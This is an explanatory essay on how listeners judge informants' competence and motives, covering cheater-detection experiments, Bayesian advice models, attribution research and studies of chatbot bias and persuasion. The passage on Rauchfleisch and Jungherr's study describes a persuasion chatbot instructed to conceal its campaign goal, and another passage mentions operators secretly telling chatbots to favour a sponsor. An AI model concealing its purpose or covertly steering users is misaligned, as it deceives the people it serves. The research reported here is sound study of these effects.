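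The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different objection. In the version with letters and numbers, people have to test whether a conditional statement is true, but in a social contract they take the rule for granted and check whether people are following it, which may be easier. David Buller made a similar criticism in *Adapting Minds* (2005). Their point is a good explanation of why people do better with social rules than with letters and numbers. However, all the rules in the four experiments by Cosmides and colleagues stated requirements, and scores still ranged from 26% to 80%. In the school experiments the rule stayed the same while the scores changed, so the rule's logic cannot explain why people searched less well for accidents.

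If people have a special mechanism for dealing with cheats, they might also be expected to remember cheats particularly well. *Trustworthy Tricksters* reviews research suggesting that people remember whoever violates their expectations, which means cheats when most people cooperate and trustworthy people when cooperation is rare. This fits a general ability to notice the unexpected better than a mechanism devoted to cheats.

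None of the critics' objections removes the effect of accidents, but the critics have shown that a special mechanism is not the only possible explanation. A general tendency to look for what matters could produce the same pattern. In an exchange, a partner's intentions help predict whether he will cheat again, whereas toxic gas is dangerous whatever anyone intended. For judging informants, the pattern matters more than whether a special mechanism produces it.

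### From cheats to bad informants

Telling someone something is in some ways like an exchange. The listener gives the speaker some influence over what she believes, and the speaker owes her the truth in return. A liar takes the influence without providing the truth. If people treat testimony this way, we should expect them to look for speakers who deceive on purpose and gain by it, and they may overlook a friend who misremembers what a leaflet said.

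But the reason for forgiving accidents in an exchange does not apply well to informants. Someone who forgets to repay a favour once will usually repay the next one, whereas someone who is sincerely wrong about a drug dose will probably repeat the error until somebody corrects her. Her mistake is therefore good evidence about what she will say next, and natural selection could have favoured listeners who remembered it. The idea that people ignore honest error also fits poorly with the preschoolers who at first distrusted an ignorant informant more than a deceptive one, though some of them may not yet have understood deception.

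The card experiments also differ from ordinary listening. Participants knew the rule, knew someone might have broken it, and knew that turning over a card would reveal the truth. A listener often has no reason to suspect an error and no quick way to find one. Most importantly, the participants were deciding which documents to inspect, not whether to believe a statement.

The study of incentives by Bond and colleagues is more relevant, because its participants did judge statements. It shows that knowing a speaker's motive helps people separate lies from truths. But an honest error is neither a lie nor a truth, so the study doesn't show whether people overlook errors when they see no motive.

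In a direct test, different speakers would give listeners the same false statement, with the same potential for harm. Researchers would separately vary whether the speaker intended to deceive, whether she stood to gain, and whether she could easily get away with it, then measure whether listeners checked the statement before acting on it. If vigilance toward informants works like the search for cheats, people should check least when the speaker is honest and has no stake, even if they know she is often wrong. Researchers could also test whether people with brain damage that impairs their reasoning about exchange have particular trouble recognizing liars. The card experiments show that people search less well for accidental violations of an agreement, but without such evidence we can't conclude that people are also less vigilant toward accidental falsehoods.

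## Calculating how much to believe a source with nothing to gain

An adviser who profits from her advice deserves less belief than one who doesn't, but a listener also needs to know how much to believe each of them. Several researchers have approached this problem with Bayesian models, which treat beliefs as probabilities and update them according to how likely the evidence would be if each possibility were true. Here the evidence is the advice itself, so if an adviser would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, her advice should not change the listener's mind.

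### A speaker who weighs two rewards

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, describe a speaker who makes a recommendation and a listener who works out why she made it. Their model has three equations. The first gives the value to the speaker of the listener taking some action, *a*:

J(a) = λ L(a) + (1 − λ) S(a)

L(a) is the listener's reward from action a, and S(a) is the speaker's. λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 she cares only about the listener's reward, and at λ = 0 only about her own.

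The next equation gives the probability that she says a particular thing, *u*:

P(u) ∝ exp[ β × Σ J(a) π(a | u) ]

Here π(a | u) is the probability that a literal listener, who takes advice at face value, would choose action *a* after hearing *u*. Σ adds up the results for all the available actions, which gives the value the speaker expects from saying *u*. ∝ means "is proportional to", and the values are scaled so that the probabilities of everything she might say add up to 1. β measures how consistently she picks the message that serves her best, with β = 0 meaning that she picks at random.

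The last equation describes a vigilant listener, who reasons back from the advice to his own reward:

P(L | u) ∝ P(u | L, S, λ) × P(L) × P(S) × P(λ)

P(L), P(S) and P(λ) are the listener's prior beliefs about his own rewards, the speaker's rewards and her benevolence. P(u | L, S, λ) is the probability that she would give advice u, given particular values of L, S and λ. The listener averages over the values he is unsure of. In the simplest case, he knows her rewards and her benevolence and is unsure only of his own rewards.

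### Two creams and a bonus

Suppose the man with the bad back must choose between cream A and cream B. Exactly one of them works, and he thinks each is equally likely to be the one that does. The cream that works is worth 1 to him and the other is worth 0. The adviser recommends A. A literal listener would buy whichever cream she recommended, and β is 5.

If λ is 0.5 and she gets no bonus, recommending A is worth 0.5 to her when A works, and recommending B is worth 0. The exponentials of 5 × 0.5 and 5 × 0 are about 12.2 and 1, so she recommends A with probability 12.2/13.2, or 0.92. When B works, she recommends A with probability 0.08. So if she recommends A, the man should believe that A works with probability 0.92/(0.92 + 0.08) = 0.92.

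Now suppose she also gets a bonus worth 1 if he buys A. When A works, recommending it serves them both, and she does so with probability 0.993. When B works, her bonus and his interest carry equal weight but favor different products, so she recommends A half the time. If she recommends A, he should believe it works with probability 0.993/(0.993 + 0.5), or 0.67. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of benevolence.

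| Benevolence (λ) | Belief in A, no bonus | Belief in A, bonus on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The bonus makes the adviser less believable because of an effect called explaining away. Oktar and colleagues compare it to seeing water on a window and thinking it has rained. Rain seems less likely once you notice that the sprinkler is on, even though sprinklers don't affect the weather. Similarly, the bonus isn't evidence about cream A itself, but it gives the adviser another reason to recommend it. The effect nearly disappears at λ = 0.9, because an adviser who cares that much would rarely recommend the wrong cream for a bonus.

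At λ = 0 the advice is worthless even without a bonus. The adviser gains nothing from either cream and doesn't care which one works, so she picks at random, like the man at the bus stop who invents directions. An adviser with a bonus and a λ of 0.9 is far more credible than one with no bonus and a λ of 0.1.

Even slight goodwill can make a source quite believable when it has no competing incentive. If β were 20 instead of 5, the adviser with no bonus and a λ of 0.1 would deserve a belief of 0.88 rather than 0.62. If λ were 0, though, no value of β would make the adviser more believable.

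A stake can even make advice more believable. If the adviser earns her bonus only when the man buys the cream that works, she does best by telling him the truth, and he should give her advice a 0.99 probability of being right even if she is completely selfish.

### How closely people follow the model

Oktar and colleagues first tried the model on 77 people, then ran two larger experiments, reported in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. In the first larger experiment, 626 American adults read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit-card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the referral bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card for all 16 combinations. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus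 was, and the researchers used those ratings as inputs to the model.

People believed advisers less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicines. The model predicted individual participants' answers less well, with a mean correlation of 0.60. The researchers also fitted three of the model's parameters to the data, which improves any model's fit.

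A much simpler rule did just as well overall. It subtracts the adviser's incentive from her benevolence, without accounting for what she would have said otherwise. It explained 31.9% of the variation in people's answers, against 31.7% for the Bayesian model, and had no fitted parameters. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how the effect of a given increase in the bonus would vary between advisers. For example, a stranger is probably more likely than a friend to mislead you for $10.

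The second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two accounts by tying the adviser's reward to the listener's. For example, the credit-card company now split the referral bonus between adviser and listener, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Bigger incentives increased trust, as the Bayesian model predicts, whereas the simple rule predicts that they reduce it. The Bayesian model's correlation with average answers was 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's was −0.59 for credit cards, −0.21 for houses and −0.49 for medicines.

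A rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have fitted the second experiment well, but no single rule of this kind fits both experiments. People might still switch between simple rules depending on the situation. The researchers explained to participants how the rewards were linked and excluded 83 people who did not understand. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason well about a stake they understand, but it does not show that they work out stakes for themselves. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since used the same model to test how language models treat other people's advice.

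### Adding a speaker who may not know

The speaker in this model always knows which option is good for the listener, so her advice can be bad because she is selfish or careless, but never because she is mistaken. That assumption suited the credit-card story, because the adviser said she had done a lot of research. But the model doesn't account for the kind friend who misremembers the paracetamol leaflet. With a λ near 1 and no bonus, the listener in the model would believe her almost completely.

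A small extension shows what this leaves out. Suppose a source deceives with probability *m*, in which case it recommends cream A whatever the truth, as a sponsor might want. Otherwise it is honest. An honest source knows the answer with probability *c* and guesses between the two creams if it doesn't. When A works, the source recommends it with probability m + (1 − m)(1 + c)/2. When B works, it recommends A with probability m + (1 − m)(1 − c)/2. These add up to 1 + m, so with even odds at the start:

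Belief in A = [ m + (1 − m)(1 + c)/2 ] / (1 + m)

If a source never deceives but knows the answer only half the time (m = 0, c = 0.5), the listener should believe its claim with probability 0.75. If a source deceives 30% of the time but knows the answer 90% of the time (m = 0.3, c = 0.9), the probability is 0.74. The listener should trust the two sources almost equally, even though only the second deceives.

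Suppose a listener sees no motive in the honest but ignorant source and takes this as a sign of competence. He is right to rule out deception, but he also raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.9 without evidence. He gives the advice a 0.95 probability of being right when he should give it 0.75, so he expects it to be wrong one time in 20 when it is wrong one time in four.

Ruling out deception should still raise his trust somewhat. If he first thought the source deceived 30% of the time and, when honest, knew the answer half the time, his belief should have been 0.63. Learning that the source never deceives justifies raising his belief to 0.75, but he needs evidence that the source knows the answer to raise it further.

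These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *m* and *c* for a real chatbot. The results also depend on what the deceiver does. If it always named the cream that doesn't work, instead of always naming A, the second source would deserve a belief of 0.665. The two sources deserve similar belief only when they recommend A. If the second source recommends B, which it never does when deceiving, it deserves a belief of 0.95, while the first still deserves 0.75.

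### Reliability as one number or two

The illustration is a version of an older model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares that model with its main rival. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth. The listener doesn't know which, and assigns a probability to the source being reliable. The model also uses *a*, the probability that a randomiser will make this particular claim.

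The honest but ignorant source has a reliability of 0.5 in these terms, with *a* also at 0.5. The source that sometimes deceives has a higher reliability, 0.63, but it should be believed slightly less because it recommends cream A about 91% of the time when it is unreliable.

*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) treats reliability as a single number that combines competence and benevolence. An honest but incompetent source and an expert who doesn't care can therefore get the same score. This is convenient if the listener only wants to know how much to believe, but the score doesn't show whether to ask about the source's knowledge or its motives.

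In the model, a claim can also change the listener's opinion of its source. If he gives the claim a probability of 0.1 and the source a reliability of 0.5, with *a* at 0.5, hearing the claim should raise his belief in it to 0.25 and lower his estimate of the source's reliability to 0.17. If other independent sources then make the same unlikely claim, his trust in them should recover. Madsen and colleagues found this fall and recovery in people's ratings.

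The rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for sources that are worse than random, such as a systematic liar whose claims are evidence for the opposite. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested which model is closer to what people do. They asked 91 people to rate claims from 0 to 10 before and after learning who had made them. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.9 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. A source that answers at random should have left the ratings unchanged, so this result favours Olsson's model. But the unreliable sources included both a used-car salesman and a five-year-old with a toy weather station. The child has no reason to mislead anyone, and the averages do not show whether people lowered their ratings of his claims too.

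### Separating expertise from trustworthiness

Other models keep the two judgments separate. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) represents expertise and trustworthiness separately in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect the probability of which others. People's ratings in two experiments broadly matched the model. *Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016) applies a similar model to American presidential candidates. Madsen asked 252 people how likely politicians with different combinations of expertise and trustworthiness were to support a good policy and a bad one.

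With even odds at the start, their average answers imply a belief of 0.78 in a policy when the politician supporting it is a trustworthy expert, but only 0.58 when the politician is trustworthy and not an expert. People evidently don't think honesty is enough when someone tells them outright that the source lacks expertise. The mistake in the cream example is more likely when nobody tells them that.

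Their answers about untrustworthy politicians are stranger. The implied belief is 0.37 for an untrustworthy expert and 0.20 for an untrustworthy non-expert, so people thought the non-expert more misleading, even though someone who doesn't know the truth can't reliably steer people away from it. This looks like the halo effect again, although people may also have assumed that a competent politician backs some good policies for selfish reasons. Using only people's own estimates, Madsen's model still explained 82% of the variation in average beliefs about the policies. For individuals' beliefs, it explained 46% when a candidate supported a policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it.

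Children also seem to use both judgments when they choose whom to believe. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a model of a learner who infers an informant's knowledge and helpfulness together, while also learning the right names for things. Its predictions correlated at 0.82 with four-year-olds' choices across four sets of experiments, and versions with only knowledge or only helpfulness could not explain the results. To fit three-year-olds' choices, the researchers had to assume that these children have a much stronger expectation that people are helpful. That could be why the three-year-olds in Mascaro and Sperber's study still believed a known liar, though they may not have known what "liar" means.

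None of these two-part models has a separate term for indifference. Hu and Ho (2024), in *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility*, come closest to supplying one. In their model, a source has some level of knowledge, may or may not want to inform the listener, and may or may not want to push him in one direction. If it wants neither, it has no reason to prefer one answer to another, however much it knows. A listener using this model could find no bias and still doubt that the source was trying to inform him. Hu and Ho have so far only run simulations, so it isn't clear whether people reason this way.

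People can learn to distinguish such sources by their records, at least in a simple game. In *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between a blue and a green policy after seeing how many of a news station's five experts endorsed each. Each expert was right 75% of the time at a helpful station, 50% at a random one, and 25% at a lying one. Experts at a biased station endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better, and 50% of the time when green was better. If only three of the biased station's five experts endorse blue, a listener who knows about the bias should put the probability that blue is better at just 0.19.

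Participants initially assumed that stations were helpful, and generally learned to respond differently to each kind of station. When they got only unreliable feedback about which policy had been better, they still learned, but they struggled to notice bias. Buying a cream is more like this harder version, because a sore back often gets better by itself, so the buyer can't be sure whether the advice was good.

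## Knowledge bias and reporting bias in how audiences explain a message

Oktar and colleagues' model requires a listener to put numbers on a speaker's goodwill and rewards, but he usually has only a few facts about her, such as where she used to work or whom she is addressing. In the 1970s, social psychologists proposed that audiences use such facts to explain why a speaker took her position. This is called the attribution account of persuasion, because "attribution" is psychologists' term for explaining someone's behaviour.

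Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes how audiences explain a message. Audience members first use what they know about the speaker and the setting to predict what she will say. After hearing the message, they ask why she said it. If the message matches their prediction, her background or situation already explains it, and they suspect bias. If it contradicts their prediction, those explanations fail, and they conclude that the facts led her to it. How biased they think she is then affects how far they change their minds.

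For example, the man with the bad back expects the manufacturer's salesman to encourage heavy use of paracetamol. If the salesman says that eight grams a day is safe, the man can attribute the claim to the salesman's pay. A warning never to exceed four grams a day is easier to believe because the salesman's pay gives him no reason to say it.

The account distinguishes two biases that an audience may suspect in a speaker. An audience suspects knowledge bias when it believes that the speaker's understanding of the facts is skewed. For example, a liver specialist who mostly sees overdoses might sincerely think paracetamol more dangerous than it is. An audience suspects reporting bias when it believes that the speaker is unwilling to say what she knows. For example, a doctor with a very anxious patient might play down a risk that she fully understands. The specialist's bias is a problem of competence,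 while the doctor's is a problem of benevolence, even though the doctor means to be kind.

### A speech about a river

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested both biases in 1978 with 355 undergraduates. As Wood describes it, the students read about a small western town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. Rapid changes might cause the company financial problems, while gradual ones might permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting the environmental side.

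To suggest a knowledge bias, the researchers told some students that the politician had previously sided with industry or with environmentalists. To suggest a reporting bias, they described his audience as either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. Students would expect his pro-environment speech from a former environmentalist or a politician facing environmentalists, and would expect the opposite from an industry man or a politician facing company workers.

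In both cases, the speech persuaded students less when it matched their expectations, but only the audience affected how sincere the speaker seemed. Students thought that a man who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear might not mean it. They believed a former environmentalist was sincere but discounted his speech because they thought his view of the issue was skewed.

Wood followed this up in a thesis that Eagly supervised. In her experiment, 288 female students read two interviews with a student called Jim. In the first, Jim was strongly for or against unlimited free speech. In the second, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side opposite to the reader's. Students rated him as less biased when his position on pornography was unexpected given his view on free speech. They found him equally sincere either way, as with the former environmentalist.

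Jim also persuaded students more when he defied their expectations, but the effect was weak, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Evidence is also mixed that audiences credit a surprising message to the facts. In the river experiment, students did not rate "facts" as a bigger influence on the speaker when he defied expectations. In the later experiment they did, but researchers had changed the wording to "factual evidence". Wood thinks the new wording explains the difference. If so, the result is rather sensitive to how researchers phrase the question.

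### Discounting, and arguing against one's own interest

The account relies on the psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting and augmentation principles. Discounting means that people give less weight to one possible cause when another could also explain what happened. Augmentation means that they give a cause more weight when what happened did so despite pressure against it.

In the cream example, discounting lowered the buyer's warranted belief in the adviser from 0.92 to 0.67 when she had a bonus on the cream she recommended. A bonus can also make her advice more convincing if she recommends the other cream, which is augmentation. Suppose that this adviser, who cares equally about her own interests and the buyer's, has a bonus on cream A but recommends B. She would do this half the time if B worked, but less than 1% of the time if A worked, so the buyer should believe her with probability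 0.99.

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued that the courts should have more power, which was against his own interest, but not when he argued that they should have less. Arguing against one's interest rules out greed as an explanation, but not ignorance. For example, a salesman who warns a customer against buying his own product may be wrong about it.

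### Honest people with skewed views

In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue that some earlier researchers conflated bias, which they define as skewed perception, with untrustworthiness, which they define as dishonesty. A grandmother who sincerely believes that her grandson is the best pianist in the school is biased, but she isn't lying. Two of their experiments clarified the distinction, and three more showed that a source who seemed biased could be less credible and less persuasive, beyond any effect of seeming dishonest, inexpert or dislikable.

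A simple check on competence can therefore miss bias. A biased source should fail the check because her picture of the facts is partly false, but her expertise may hide the bias or may even have caused it, as with the liver specialist. Asking her whether she is being honest won't help either. A listener does better to ask what she has seen and what she would have missed, or to consult someone with different experience.

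### A source with no known commitments

Suppose a source has no known commitments and no one to please. Its audience has no basis for expecting a particular message, so they cannot explain the message by bias. The obvious explanation is that the message reflects the facts. On this account, the man with the bad back should conclude that the plain chatbot gave eight grams as the limit because eight grams is safe.

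This is reasoning by elimination, which works only if the list of possible causes is complete. Wood lists three: the speaker's characteristics, pressures in the situation, and external reality. A bad memory could count as a characteristic, but nobody would expect it to make the kind friend say eight grams rather than two. The listener therefore has no expectation for her message to confirm, and is likely to overlook her memory as a cause. The same applies when a language model produces a plausible but false number.

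Even if the list were complete, such a source should get only moderate credit. The audience has no bias to discount, but the source also hasn't resisted any pressure to say something else. Likewise, the adviser with no bonus deserved more belief than one who recommended what her bonus rewarded, and less than one who recommended against it.

Wood's experiment included a test of this, because some students learned nothing about Jim's views on free speech. Their opinions changed neither significantly more nor significantly less than those of students who saw him meet or defy expectations. But they credited his position to factual evidence less than students who saw him defy expectations did, and about as much as those who saw him meet them. How far he persuaded these students depended slightly more on how many of his arguments they remembered than on how biased they thought he was.

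People who know nothing about a speaker do not automatically attribute the message to the facts. They may assume that the speaker has some background that would explain the opinion, even if nobody has told them what it is. If they don't assume this about a chatbot, they might be more likely to attribute its message to the facts than a person's.

People can also infer a bias after they hear the message. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people think they see the world as it is, and so take disagreement as a sign that something has distorted the other person's view. The students' ratings partly fit this. They thought Jim less objective when he took an extreme position against theirs, although he was no less persuasive. If the argument is right, people should suspect a source with no known commitments mainly when they already disagree with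 it. The man with the bad back has no opinion about the safe dose, so he lacks even this reason to be suspicious.

### Two kinds of skew in a language model

A language model can have both kinds of bias. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) traces chatbot bias largely to the training data, and adds that the human ratings used in post-training may also be biased and neglect minority preferences. Gaps in the training data resemble a knowledge bias, since the model has less to draw on where the text is sparse or one-sided. Tuning a model toward what raters or owners prefer is more like a reporting bias, since it can steer the model away from an answer it could otherwise have produced. The clearest example of reporting bias is an operator's secret instruction to favour a sponsor.

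A single chatbot may show both biases. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. Bard declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. This resembles a reporting bias, because Bard evidently could produce an answer. It also gave more false information about the Russian regime in Russian and Ukrainian than in English, which may reflect a knowledge bias from its training data in those languages.

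The comparison between models and people is imperfect. A politician who flatters an audience still knows the truth and may tell it in private. Pre-training and post-training adjust the same weights, so after enough tuning toward a preferred answer, a model may no longer have a different answer to withhold. A user who sees only the answer can't tell which stage skewed it, and the company may not know either.

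### What people expect from a chatbot

Many people seem to regard machines as impartial. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which people thought that bad intentions and self-interest influenced algorithms' decisions less than humans' decisions. It also cites a study in which participants saw medical AI systems as objective and impartial even when the systems reproduced biases in their training data. One possible reason is the machine heuristic, which *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) describes as a mental shortcut of attributing machine characteristics to a source. Chatbots' own answers encourage the impression of impartiality. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT says it holds no political views when asked directly, although tests of its answers have repeatedly found that they lean left.

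This expectation may affect what people ask. In an experiment reported in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 520 people discussed a personal decision they were unsure about with either an AI system or what they took to be a human. They sent the AI more messages that treated it as an oracle. The researchers suggest people may do this because they see AI as more correct and objective. However, the experiment varied only who people thought they were talking to, so other differences between humans and machines could also explain the result.

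People readily see a slant in chatbots' answers when someone asks them to look for one. For *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that they saw this lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), people saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

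People can notice a slant without attributing it to a motive, though. A left-leaning answer could come from left-leaning training text that nobody chose for its politics, or from a company that wants to promote its views, and participants did not have to say which they suspected. They also compared anonymous answers side by side, which ordinary users rarely do. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an American experiment from late 2025 and early 2026 in which most people who had received no warning did not have strong opinions about the models' political bias. This suggests that many people have not considered what a chatbot might favour, rather than having concluded that it favours nothing.

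*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) found that AI-written policy messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and that labeling the author as an AI or a human made no significant difference. If people firmly believed that machines had no motive, and trusted them more for it, the AI label should have made the messages more persuasive.

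Other results conflict. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people who believed they had debated an AI moved further toward their opponent's view, but this was a correlation, and changing their minds may have affected their guess about the opponent. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people in which talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was human. People may see a machine as less self-interested but also as less competent or less likeable, and these effects could cancel out.

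### Warning people about bias or intent

The experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison comes close to comparing knowledge bias with reporting bias. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the political party they opposed, so it might "inadvertently" reflect that party's views. This warning, which described a knowledge bias with no motive, reduced the change in people's beliefs by 23%.

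Other participants read a similar warning that also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the opposing party. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. All of this was true, so Altman's record offered a plausible motive for a slant in either direction. This version reduced the change in beliefs by 28%, but the margins of error overlap considerably, so suggesting a motive may have added little. As with the former environmentalist in the river experiment, people can discount a source because they think its information is skewed, even if nobody intended the skew.

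Intent can matter a great deal when people learn about it explicitly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Everyone learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. At least 98% of participants in each group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. But when participants also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

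The disclosure revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made people more resistant. It does show that people who know they are talking to a machine, and even that a campaign is behind it, don't fully allow for its purpose until someone tells them what it is. Half of the effect remained even after the disclosure, perhaps because an argument can be good no matter who makes it.

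*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) gives the account less support. In the study, 1,983 American partisans discussed an issue with a chatbot that had been given a party identity and a position. The account predicts that a chatbot that shared a participant's party but disagreed with him would be unusually persuasive, because its party could not explain its view. After such conversations, participants felt less warmly toward their own party but did not change their positions on the issue. Their opinions may have been hard to change because they had chosen issues that mattered to them. They may also have doubted that a chatbot could be truly committed to a party.

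Noticing a slant may not protect people either. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which about half of the people who used a politically biased model correctly called it biased afterwards, but it had influenced them as much as those who noticed nothing. The people who noticed may have differed from the others in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison with the experiments that assigned warnings at random. But the result fits the attribution account, in which people need an expectation before they hear the message. Someone who has been warned can question each claim as it arrives, whereas someone who spots the slant at the end has to work out which of their new beliefs came from it.

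## Overheard messages and the absence of persuasive intent

A listener who overhears a message has a reason to rule out that the speaker wants to change his mind, whereas a warning gives him a reason to suspect it. Suppose the man with the bad back is sitting on a train behind two pharmacists, and one tells the other that cream A works and cream B doesn't. She doesn't know he is there, so she can't be trying to sell him anything.

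Psychologists have long suspected that people find overheard messages more persuasive than messages aimed at them. The argument is that a speaker who doesn't know a listener will hear her cannot have chosen her words for their effect on him. Whatever she might gain from his believing her therefore can't explain why she said them. He should then give more weight to the remaining explanations, including that she said them because they are true.

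This is discounting in reverse, and the effect can be large. Suppose the buyer in the cream example overhears the adviser with the bonus recommending cream A to a colleague. She cares about the colleague as much as she does about the buyer, but earns nothing from the colleague's purchases. Her bonus can't have affected this recommendation, so the buyer's belief should rise from 0.67 to 0.92, as if she had no bonus.

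Overhearing, however, removes only the reporting bias aimed at the eavesdropper. The pharmacist isn't talking to the man, but she may want to impress her colleague or cover up a mistake. Overhearing also doesn't reduce knowledge bias, since a friend who misremembers a leaflet will give the same wrong dose whether or not she knows who is listening. People can also stage a conversation. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan mentions commercials that imitate private chats, and agencies that pay writers to pose online as delighted customers and make deliberate typing errors.

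### Experiments on overhearing

In 1962, Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested whether overheard messages are more persuasive. According to Macmillan, participants believed they were listening to two graduate students talking in another room. They were hearing a recording, so the words did not depend on who was listening. Some participants thought the speakers knew they were being overheard, while others thought the speakers did not know. The second group was more likely to move toward the speakers' opinions.

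The topics included whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether husbands should spend more time at home. Overhearing made a difference only to listeners whom the topic concerned, such as smokers in the first case and married women in the second. One possible reason is that people with no stake in a question don't expect anyone to try to influence them on it, so overhearing has no suspicion to remove. Another is that the affected listeners liked what they heard. Smokers would be glad to learn that smoking was safer than they had feared.

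In a 1965 experiment that supports the second explanation, Timothy Brock and Lee Becker found that overhearing a message made it more persuasive only when the listener already found its position acceptable. This is a problem for the argument from intent, because people are most suspicious of a speaker who tells them something unwelcome, so removing the suspicion should help most there. Perhaps listeners have other reasons to reject an unwelcome message, such as their own counterarguments, that remain without the suspicion. If so, overhearing does little to change people's minds, though it makes agreeable messages easier to believe.

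This evidence is weak. It comes from a few experiments in the 1960s, and the effect appeared only for some listeners and some messages, so each important comparison relied on part of an already small sample. There appears to be no direct modern replication. The closest later work may be on radio advertising. *Hey, I like this radio commercial. But why?* (Janssen, 2020) cites research in which commercials written as a dialogue produced better attitudes toward the product than other commercials. But a dialogue may also be livelier than a monologue, and listeners know that a commercial is trying to sell something.

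### Advice compared with spying

A more recent experiment replaced the overheard conversation with a secretly observed answer. In Watson and Morgan (2024), *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, two players answered the same questions online, one after the other. After making a first attempt, the second player saw either advice from the first player or the answer the first player had actually given, which the researchers called "spying". They also varied whether the payoffs encouraged cooperation, competition, or neither.

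Competition should make spying more valuable, because a player who gains from her rival's mistakes has a reason to give bad advice, but her own answer shows what she thinks. As the researchers predicted, advice was least honest when the players competed, and what the second player saw had the least influence overall. Second players preferred to spy when given a choice.

Unexpectedly, spying influenced second players more than advice did when they could not choose what to see, but less when they could. Both patterns held whatever the payoffs. The reversal may have occurred because the minority of players who preferred advice followed it closely. Spying's advantage between cooperating players is harder to explain. They had no reason to mislead each other, so the advantage should have shrunk or disappeared if it came only from suspicion of motives. Players may have thought that people take more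 care over their own answers than over advice.

The size of the advantage is unclear, because Watson and Morgan's published conference abstract reports only the direction of each result. The experiment shows that people prefer information that a rival hasn't had a chance to distort, but it offers less support for the idea that they trust observed answers *because* nobody was trying to influence them.

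### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a broader account of how people deal with persuasion. They used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn over their lives about what salespeople, advertisers and politicians want, what tactics they use and how to respond. This knowledge helps only when people recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A customer who knows that "last one in stock" is a sales tactic can discount it in a shop, but may not think to do so when a friend says the same thing.

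People are less likely to recognize an intent to persuade when they overhear a message, and more likely to recognize it when they are forewarned that someone will try to persuade them. Macmillan cites 1979 work by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in which forewarned people were less convinced by arguments on issues they cared about. The effect Walster and Festinger found was also limited to topics that mattered to the listener, which suggests that intent matters mainly when people have a view to defend.

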